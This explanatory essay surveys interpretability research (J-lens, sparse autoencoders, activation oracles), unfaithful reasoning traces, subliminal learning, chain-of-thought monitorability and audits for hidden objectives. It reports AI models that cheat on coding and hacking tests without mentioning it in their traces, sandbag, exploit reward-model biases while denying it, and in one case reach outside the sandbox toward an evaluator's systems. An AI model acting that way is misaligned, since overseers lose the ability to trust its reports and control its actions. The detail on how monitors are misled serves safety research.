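The logit lens decodes a whole vector at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to first split the vector into feature directions, only a few of which are active at any one token. The features in the attribution graph for 36 + 59 came from a similar network.

Training finds the directions but doesn't name them, so a person or a language model has to label each one, usually after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Researchers can also apply the logit lens to a direction to see which words it makes more likely.

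Either kind of label can be too narrow. Someone who had seen one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features active only in sums would have labelled it "6 + 9 in arithmetic", but it was also active where the model had to work out the year of a journal volume. One way to test a label is to use it to predict where the feature will be active in new texts.

### Models that describe activations

No single word can express that a user has confused two dates. For descriptions of that kind, researchers use language models.

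In Patchscopes (2024), the model under study interprets its own activations. The researcher copies a vector from one run into a second prompt, such as one that asks the model to repeat or explain a word, and the model continues as if the vector belonged there. An activation oracle is a model trained to take in activations and answer questions about them in English. It learns from examples whose answers the trainers know, and people can then ask it about activations they don't understand. A natural-language autoencoder has one part that describes a vector in words and another that tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, so it doesn't require known answers.

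Gurnee and colleagues point out that such methods can express ideas and relations that word lists can't, but need much more computation and are more likely to give descriptions with no basis in the activations. An oracle could also reach a correct answer by inferring it rather than reading it from the activations. Suppose the activations encode the phrase "the animal that spins webs", and someone asks the oracle which animal they represent. The oracle can infer "spider" itself, even if the model under study never did. The probes for code vulnerabilities had a similar problem, since they may have detected only the words the model had just read.

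Rebuilding the vector from a description doesn't rule out errors in the description either. The two parts of an autoencoder could come to use words with meanings only they share, like the program that added 10 to every number it wrote.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), also gives word lists but computes them differently. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

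For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activations at token t would change the final-layer vector at that token and every later one. These sensitivities form a table called a Jacobian. They averaged it over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, ℓ), for all t′ ≥ t

The reading is then

probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

If J(ℓ) leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Suppose an early layer of the invented model stores "spider" as (1, 0). The logit lens gives "Tuesday" a probability of 84 per cent. If the later layers on average turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), the J-lens applies the same change and decodes the vector as "spider".

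Averaging over many prompts matters because a concept can affect the output in many ways. In a single prompt, the vector for "spider" might mainly raise the probability of "8". The average mostly reflects the vector's tendency to raise the probability of "spider".

Each token in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors could produce practically any activation. The J-space therefore includes only combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. To find the J-space part of an activation, the researchers look for the combination closest to it. The remainder lies outside the J-space.

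They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of its layers, the readings were mostly noise. In later layers, the readings often named things the model was working on, before switching to the next token in the last few layers. In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. The copied sentence contained no sign of the calculation, but halfway through the word "crookedly", the readings moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers, and ended with the rest of the word.

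### Swapping a spider for an ant

To find out whether the model uses these words, Gurnee and colleagues gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

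The method also worked on a planned rhyme. After a line ending in "night", the model was about to finish its couplet with "the coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" before the second line began. When the researchers swapped in "light", the model wrote "morning light", changing the word before the rhyme as well.

On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept for a randomly chosen alternative produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swaps of the answer itself, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. That makes another explanation less likely, namely that the vector for "spider" might already contain some "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly.

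The researchers also had to show that the J-space was special, since a direction outside it might encode the spider just as well. They represented each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split this average into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the much larger remainder. On 90 questions, swapping each part had these effects:

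| What the researchers swapped | Expected new answer |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside it | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The part of the activations outside the J-space lost most of its effect when it could no longer change the J-space. This is much stronger evidence than a list of plausible words, because it shows that a small, readable part of the activations accounts for most of the effect on this kind of question.

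### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance of the activations beyond what random directions would explain. A component this small can still have a large effect on the computation because, in the layers where the J-space is active, the next feed-forward step amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. How much of the computation bypasses the J-space depends on the task.

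Gurnee and colleagues showed this with short passages in Spanish. The J-lens readings included "Spanish" whatever the task. When they swapped it for "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the text in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence.

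A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readings. When asked to continue a text with lines of about 46 characters, the model broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. The J-lens showed no numbers until the researchers asked how long the line was. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap had no effect on the line breaks.

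In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was likely to say next. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. Translation, summaries and sonnets also got much worse. The removal had almost no effect on sentiment classification, finding answers in a text, or MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers a wide range of academic subjects. The MMLU result does not fit neatly with Anthropic's summary that Claude "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

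The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working. The researchers suggest that the model wrote down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space. A trace can therefore replace some of this internal storage, which fits the view of traces as stored state.

### What the J-space study does not claim

The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim a similarity of function. They take no position on whether language models have experiences, and they don't claim that a transformer reproduces the theory's whole architecture. For example, the brain's workspace relies on recurrent loops, which an ordinary transformer lacks within a single pass.

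They also call the J-lens approximate and incomplete. It can show only concepts that have a token of their own, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these ideas are related. Some readings make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether that is noise or meaning they failed to recognise. They also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space or explain how a concept gets into it.

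The most important limit for safety is that the paper doesn't claim all planning or deception must pass through the J-space. A harmful behaviour that training had made routine might bypass it, as line breaking does.

### Answers that can be decoded before the trace ends

Researchers can also compare readings like these with the reasoning trace as the model writes it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answer could be settled in its activations before the trace revealed it, especially on easier tasks. But on some harder tasks, the answer the model favored changed partway through the trace.

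Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured the timing step by step. They tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 families, on seven sets of problems in mathematics, logic, planning and science. After each step of a trace, they recorded whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether the answer had appeared in the text. Their score is the share of steps on which these two results matched.

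Suppose the lens finds the answer from step 2 onward in a ten-step trace, but the answer first appears in the text at step 8. The lens and the text match at step 1 and at steps 8 to 10, which is four steps out of ten, so the score is 0.4. The average across all models and problem sets was 0.62. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.91 on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.04 on ProsQA, a planning task.

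The researchers classified 58 per cent of the mismatches they detected as "confabulated steps", in which the model seems to have settled on its answer but continues to write what looks like reasoning. When they cut a trace at such a step, accuracy was almost 8 percentage points higher than when they cut it at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps with text from elsewhere barely changed accuracy.

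This is good evidence that many steps contributed little to the answer, but weaker evidence that the model had settled on the answer before the trace stated it. The paper describes a step as confabulated if the lens reading differs from the text and barely changes. Steps after the text has stated the answer could also fit this description if the lens reading stays low, and cutting or replacing the remaining text would then do little harm too. In addition, 85 per cent of the confabulated steps occurred without "premature convergence", in which the answer appears in the lens reading at least two steps before the text states it.

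The lens may also miss answers. When Li, Yang and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes, the two methods agreed on only about three-quarters of the steps, and nearly all the disagreements were steps where only Patchscopes found the answer. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the lens is conservative. If so, models may often reach answers earlier than the lens indicates, but some of the answers Patchscopes found could also be false positives. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model reached a wrong one.

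Scores tended to be lower where written reasoning helped accuracy most (r = −0.42). ProsQA accounts for much of this relationship, and a rank correlation was not significant, so the result doesn't establish that the most useful traces are generally the least reliable about timing.

### Detectors that compare activations with the trace

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the J-lens to build a classifier meant to detect unfaithful reasoning traces from a model's activations. They divided each trace into five stages and looked for words whose J-lens vectors distinguished faithful from unfaithful traces for the same question. On one dataset, words such as "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess" were stronger in the activations for faithful traces. The classifier uses how strong such words are, where in the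 network and the trace they appear, and how they change.

They tested it on BonaFide, a set of 1,016 traces in which the answer followed a misleading hint, and on four parts of FaithCoT-Bench, whose traces experts had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, with activations from Qwen3-4B. Guessing would give 0.5.

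| Traces | Model judging the text | Probe on the last tokens | J-lens classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (hints) | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| HLE-Bio (biology) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The classifier averaged 0.74 with activations from Llama 3.1 8B, almost the same as with Qwen. It did better than the alternatives, but the judges that read only the text were small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A stronger judge might have narrowed the gap.

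A larger problem is that many of the activations did not come from the model that wrote the trace. Ten models wrote the BonaFide traces, and four, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench. Wang, He and colleagues fed the finished traces to Qwen and Llama and recorded those models' activations. The classifier may therefore be good at detecting suspicious text, but for most traces it can't show what the original model computed.

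Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, used activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they name as the model that wrote the traces. For each sentence, they picked a few tokens where the model was uncertain and a different choice would have changed what followed. They built a small attribution graph around these tokens and used a neural network to compress it into a vector. A second vector represented the written sentence. They then linked the sentences of a trace into two networks, one using the graph vectors and one using the sentence vectors, and treated a large distance between the networks as a sign that the trace was unfaithful.

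This detector was right on 69 per cent of the LogiQA traces and 78 per cent of the TruthfulQA traces. It scored 77 per cent on one of AQuA and HLE-Bio and 78 per cent on the other, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which is which. The best judge reading only the text scored between 53 and 74 per cent.

Accuracy alone is a generous measure here. Wang, He and colleagues count 68 per cent of the LogiQA traces in the whole benchmark as faithful, along with 72 per cent of the TruthfulQA traces and 77 per cent of the AQuA traces. If the traces in the test had a similar balance, always answering "faithful" would have been almost as accurate as the detector on some sets, but would have caught no unfaithful traces. The detector does catch some, and its F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, range from 61 to 80 per cent.

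The method also represents each written sentence as an average of the model's activations at layer 15, so it compares two summaries of activations, not a computation with the meaning of a sentence. In FaithCoT-Bench, people labeled reasoning "unfaithful" based on signs such as whether it seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. A detector trained on these labels learns to predict those people's judgments, and they could not observe the computation either.

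### Whether the words are true

The output of a lens or an oracle is also readable text, and it can mislead in the same way as a reasoning trace. Only the swap showed that the word "spider" described something the model was using. "Spanish" was just as readable when the model continued the passage, but swapping it had no effect.

Swaps often fail. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another on prompts that asked various questions about it. If they swapped France for China, for example, the model should give China's capital, language and continent. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it in a way that doesn't match the J-lens vectors. The failed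 swaps don't show which explanation is right.

Another check is to plant a fact in a model and see whether the method finds it. An earlier team had trained a model to write answers that suit the supposed biases of the systems that score them, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes, and to hide this aim. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" as the model began to answer even unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither in the model that had it. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and they counted a word if it appeared anywhere in the top 25. Someone without that knowledge would have seen the two words mixed with ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat".

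A planted fact can also show up in a misleading form. In another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the readings included "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" as it began ordinary coding requests. The same words had appeared earlier, after the model trained on documents describing such cheating but before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. They may then have reflected what the model had read about rather than what it was going to do.

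The researchers also tested a prediction of their theory. If silent reasoning uses representations of things the model might say, teaching a model what to say when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks it to. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections partway through tasks, without training it on the behaviour itself. They then asked it for a progress report after an agent had faked a software bug. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On a second test, in which the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, removing the directions for such words reversed only part of the improvement.

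Predicting individual actions from a reading is harder. In one experiment, the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing the option it had earlier rejected, on questions such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases, even though "BUT" had appeared strongly in the readings immediately after the choice, suggesting that it would object.

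## Which level of readability three safety tasks need

A developer can check training data by reading it, catch misbehaviour while a model works by having a monitor read the model's reasoning trace, and look for a concealed objective in the model's activations. Researchers have tried all three, and the level of readability that seems natural for a task is not always enough.

### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

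Developers often use distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that the student can also pick up traits unrelated to that output. In one experiment, they told a teacher that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training.

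The training data consist of lines such as "845, 778, 982", an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). That paper also describes how a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a strong preference for cats may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" rather than just "cat".

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces, and some students picked up harmful tendencies from a misaligned teacher. When they asked a language model to classify the number lists, it could not identify the trait, and neither could a model given many of the lists in its prompt. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, they acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits and that more complex ones need further study.

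### Why the starting model matters

Transfer in these experiments worked mainly when the teacher and the student came from the same model. An invented model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why. Both weights start at 0, and the model computes two scores:

- owl score = w₁
- number score = 0.5w₁ + w₂

Training the teacher to like owls raises w₁ to 1. This also raises its number score to 0.5, although nobody trained it on numbers. The student starts from the same weights the teacher started from and learns only to match the teacher's number score. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that score, so the student ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, which raises its owl score to 0.2.

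A student model with a different starting point might have a number score of −0.5w₁ + w₂. To match the same 0.5, it would move to w₁ = −0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, and its owl score would fall.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for small training steps. Let J be the table of each output's sensitivity to each weight, and let Δ be the teacher's change in weights. With squared error, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative, so this step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. The proof requires both models to have the same J, and therefore the same starting weights.

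Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait in the activations of two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They measured the average shift in the teacher's activations between a neutral prompt and one such as "You love cats", which gave them a single vector. When they added this vector to a model without the prompt, students trained on that model's numbers picked up the trait. When they kept the prompt but removed the vector, the students picked up almost none of the trait.

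Training on the numbers gave the student a similar vector. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed over half the trait. The result also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For 4 of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector to Qwen never made it name the animal, and students didn't learn to prefer these animals either.

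Blank and colleagues think such a vector has two effects. It makes the model talk about cats, an effect that would be similar in any model, and it changes which numbers the model chooses in ways specific to that model. A student with different internal representations can't use the second effect to recover the first. In one test, vectors from OLMo, another open-weight model, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

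A shared starting model is not strictly necessary, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that differ in controlled ways, such as in the random weights they had before pretraining or in the text they then learned from. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did:

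| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
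| OLMo: different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the number of successes in any row. But the medians leave out the students that did not beat every control, so the typical gain was even smaller in most rows. This hardly changes the practical advice, since data from a copy of the same model are much riskier than data from a different model, which still carry some risk.

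Researchers also disagree about which training methods produce the effect. Blank and colleagues saw it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and only with optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues saw it without either when they trained all of a Pythia model's weights with a plain optimizer, so neither is essential in every model.

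### What a reader of the data would miss

The signal in the numbers is sometimes simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then replaced each number in an unbiased model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. These lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Earlier studies of chat models found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

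A careful reader could therefore notice that some numbers were unusually common. But this would not reveal a fondness for elephants, because only the model's weights connect those numbers to elephants. Similarly, the token numbers that a network receives mean nothing without the table of vectors.

In another common form of distillation, the student writes the training text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that this passes on preferences too, even after they screened the text for the animal and related words. The preference was easier to see in the probabilities than in the text, because the teacher placed words related to its animal among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. Removing animal names from the training signal greatly reduced the transfer but did not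 end it.

Testing the student's behaviour can also miss the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, if the teacher's favourite colour is emerald, a test that only counts the answer "emerald" could miss a new preference for another colour.

The most useful fact about such data may be which model wrote them, which the data don't record. After training, a developer can also compare activations. Blank and colleagues extracted a vector from the student using only the student, the original model and some neutral prompts. A developer could add such a vector to the original model and see what changes. This would fit Cloud and colleagues' call for safety tests that monitor a model's internal mechanisms. But Blank and colleagues knew which trait to look for, and a developer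 who didn't might not recognise a subtle one.

### Three ways to test a monitor

Monitoring a model at work is easier in one respect, because the model often writes about what it is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study summarised in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025), measured how much a monitor can learn from this writing. The study used three kinds of evaluation, 13 in total, across 24 environments.

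Intervention tests change something in the model's situation and measure whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the model's behaviour. Hint tests are an example. Process tests use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that researchers can check reliably, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

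The score is the one OpenAI later used for Astra, the true positive rate (real cases caught) times the true negative rate (other cases cleared). OpenAI calls this g-mean², since it is the square of the two rates' geometric mean. Suppose a model writes 200 programs and cheats in 20 of them. Four invented monitors might do as follows:

| Monitor | Cheats caught, of 20 | Honest runs cleared, of 180 | Score | Accuracy |
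|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the trace | 18 | 171 | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86 | 94.5% |
| Reads only the actions | 8 | 171 | 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 89.5% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 180 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 90% |
| Flags everything | 20 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 10% |

The monitor that flags nothing is useless, but it would have higher accuracy than the one that reads the actions. The product avoids this problem. It also doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so tests can be compared, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise if cheating were rare.

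Intervention tests need to account for how often the model would have behaved the same way without the intervention. Suppose it picks the hinted answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and 24 of 30 with it. The rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the hint accounts for 0.6/0.8, or three-quarters, of the 24 answers. A monitor can't be expected to find evidence of the hint in the other six.

Random variation can make a hint appear to have an effect when it has none. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that this had distorted one of their own results. Late in a training run, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), but the original study marked the monitor down for missing ordinary mistakes, so the monitor seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging.

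They solve this by using 60 per cent of the runs, 18 with the intervention and 18 without, to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and the rest to calculate the score. If 4 of the 18 runs with a hint gave the hinted answer and 2 of the 18 without it did, the difference would be 11 percentage points. The threshold in this case is about 24 points, so they would drop the question.

### Traces compared with actions

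In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than those that read only the model's actions and final answers. More time to reason also helped monitors more when they could read the trace. Longer traces were easier to monitor. In the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, extra reinforcement learning did little to make traces harder to monitor.

The main exception was Scruples, a sycophancy test on which monitorability was very low. This fits the hint experiments, since a model can defer to a user's opinion without working anything out.

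Asking a model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", sometimes drew out more information. This helped most when the model had reasoned only briefly. Monitors got less information when they saw only the reply to the question and not the trace before it, so the models' reasoning revealed more than what they told the user.

These results come from 2025 models, and OpenAI has since found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI also warned in the original study that its tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests.

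More recent cybersecurity tests by the UK's AISI show why a monitor should read actions too. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. A monitor checks both the model's reasoning and its actions for rule-breaking. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, models often did not mention the cheating in their traces. In some runs, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it. When AISI set an impossible task by mistake, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. A security alert that did not depend on reading the trace caught this.

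A trace can even make a monitor worse. In AISI's late-2026 simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 51 per cent of violations with the full trace and 19 per cent without it. Exame reports that OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process full traces, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A monitor from another company might have been less easily misled by the trace. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

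One precaution is to run the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the trace, and investigate anything either run flags. In AISI's simulation, this combination would have missed at most 19 per cent of violations, but it would have produced more false alarms.

Neither text nor a second reading helps when there is no reasoning trace. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks consisted only of commands to its tools. It also reports that OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations as one alternative.

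### An audit for a hidden objective

A monitor looks for particular actions, but a model with a hidden objective may behave well while anyone is watching. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find such an objective without knowing beforehand what it was.

The J-lens later showed "reward" and "bias" in their model. They first trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to deny doing so. It also exploited some biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

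Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and examined features found by a sparse autoencoder. An auditor can combine these methods by looking up which features were active during an odd answer, then finding the training texts that activate those features most strongly. For this model, this search finds documents that describe the biases in plain English.

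The game is often cited as a success for interpretability, and it shows that features can direct an auditor to the right texts. But the fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two mattered more. Reading the data was also unusually helpful here because the developers had taught the objective through written documents. Searching the number lists, by contrast, would not reveal the preference for owls.

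### Whether internal tools help auditors

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, compared the tools directly. The researchers trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In most settings, auditors found the fact most effectively by writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue. This method requires no access to activations, unlike the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which also helped auditors.

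*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is a larger comparison, with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. It also includes an automated investigator that can use different sets of tools. The investigator did best with tools that had another language model write many varied prompts. Tools that read activations helped with some models, but less overall.

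Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator find the behaviour. The investigator had to decide when to use a tool, pick out the relevant part of the output and draw the right conclusion. A better investigator might therefore benefit more from the same tools.

Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations. The original auditing game used documents, so it may have been easier than auditing a model that acquired an unwanted aim in ordinary training.

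### What safety needs from interpretability

People who disagree about the value of traces and activations often have different tasks in mind. Korbak and colleagues see traces as a new but fragile opportunity, and want developers to keep measuring how monitorable their models are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, takes a similar view in a brief. This position suits live monitoring, where a trace only has to help a monitor catch more than it would without one. OpenAI's study supports the position for 2025 models, and the results for Astra support the warning about fragility.

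Reasoning traces can still be used for monitoring even if, as Barez and colleagues argue in *CoT Is Not Explainability*, they are not explanations. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. The trace is incomplete, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow it. Guan and colleagues consider full faithfulness too strict a condition for monitoring, and hard or impossible to measure.

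The objection is much stronger when someone needs the real reason for a decision, such as a doctor who asks why a model recommended a drug. The doctor can check the medical argument in the trace, but the recommendation may have depended on something the trace leaves out, as the hint tests showed.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people need to understand the internals of AI systems before those systems become extremely powerful. He wants methods that can reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and mentions an auditing exercise in which some teams made good use of interpretability tools. His case is strongest for hidden objectives, which a model may conceal in everything it writes, and for subliminal learning, where the training data may look harmless. The audits do not yet show that internal tools are necessary, since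 auditors have often done as well or better by prompting. The audits also fall well short of the reliability he hopes for.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They prefer to choose a task with a measurable result and try the simplest method first, which may be prompting the model or reading its trace. A method that uses activations is worth using only if it does better. Nanda also led the study of modular addition, which explained a whole network, but one with only a single layer.

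This is the right standard for comparing auditing tools, and *AuditBench* applies much the same one. Its weakness is that the results depend on the models in the benchmark. Researchers have to confirm that a planted behaviour is present, usually by prompting the model until it appears, which favours behaviours that prompts can bring out. An internal tool that adds little in such tests could still be the only way to find an aim that affects the model's behaviour only in a situation no auditor thinks to simulate.
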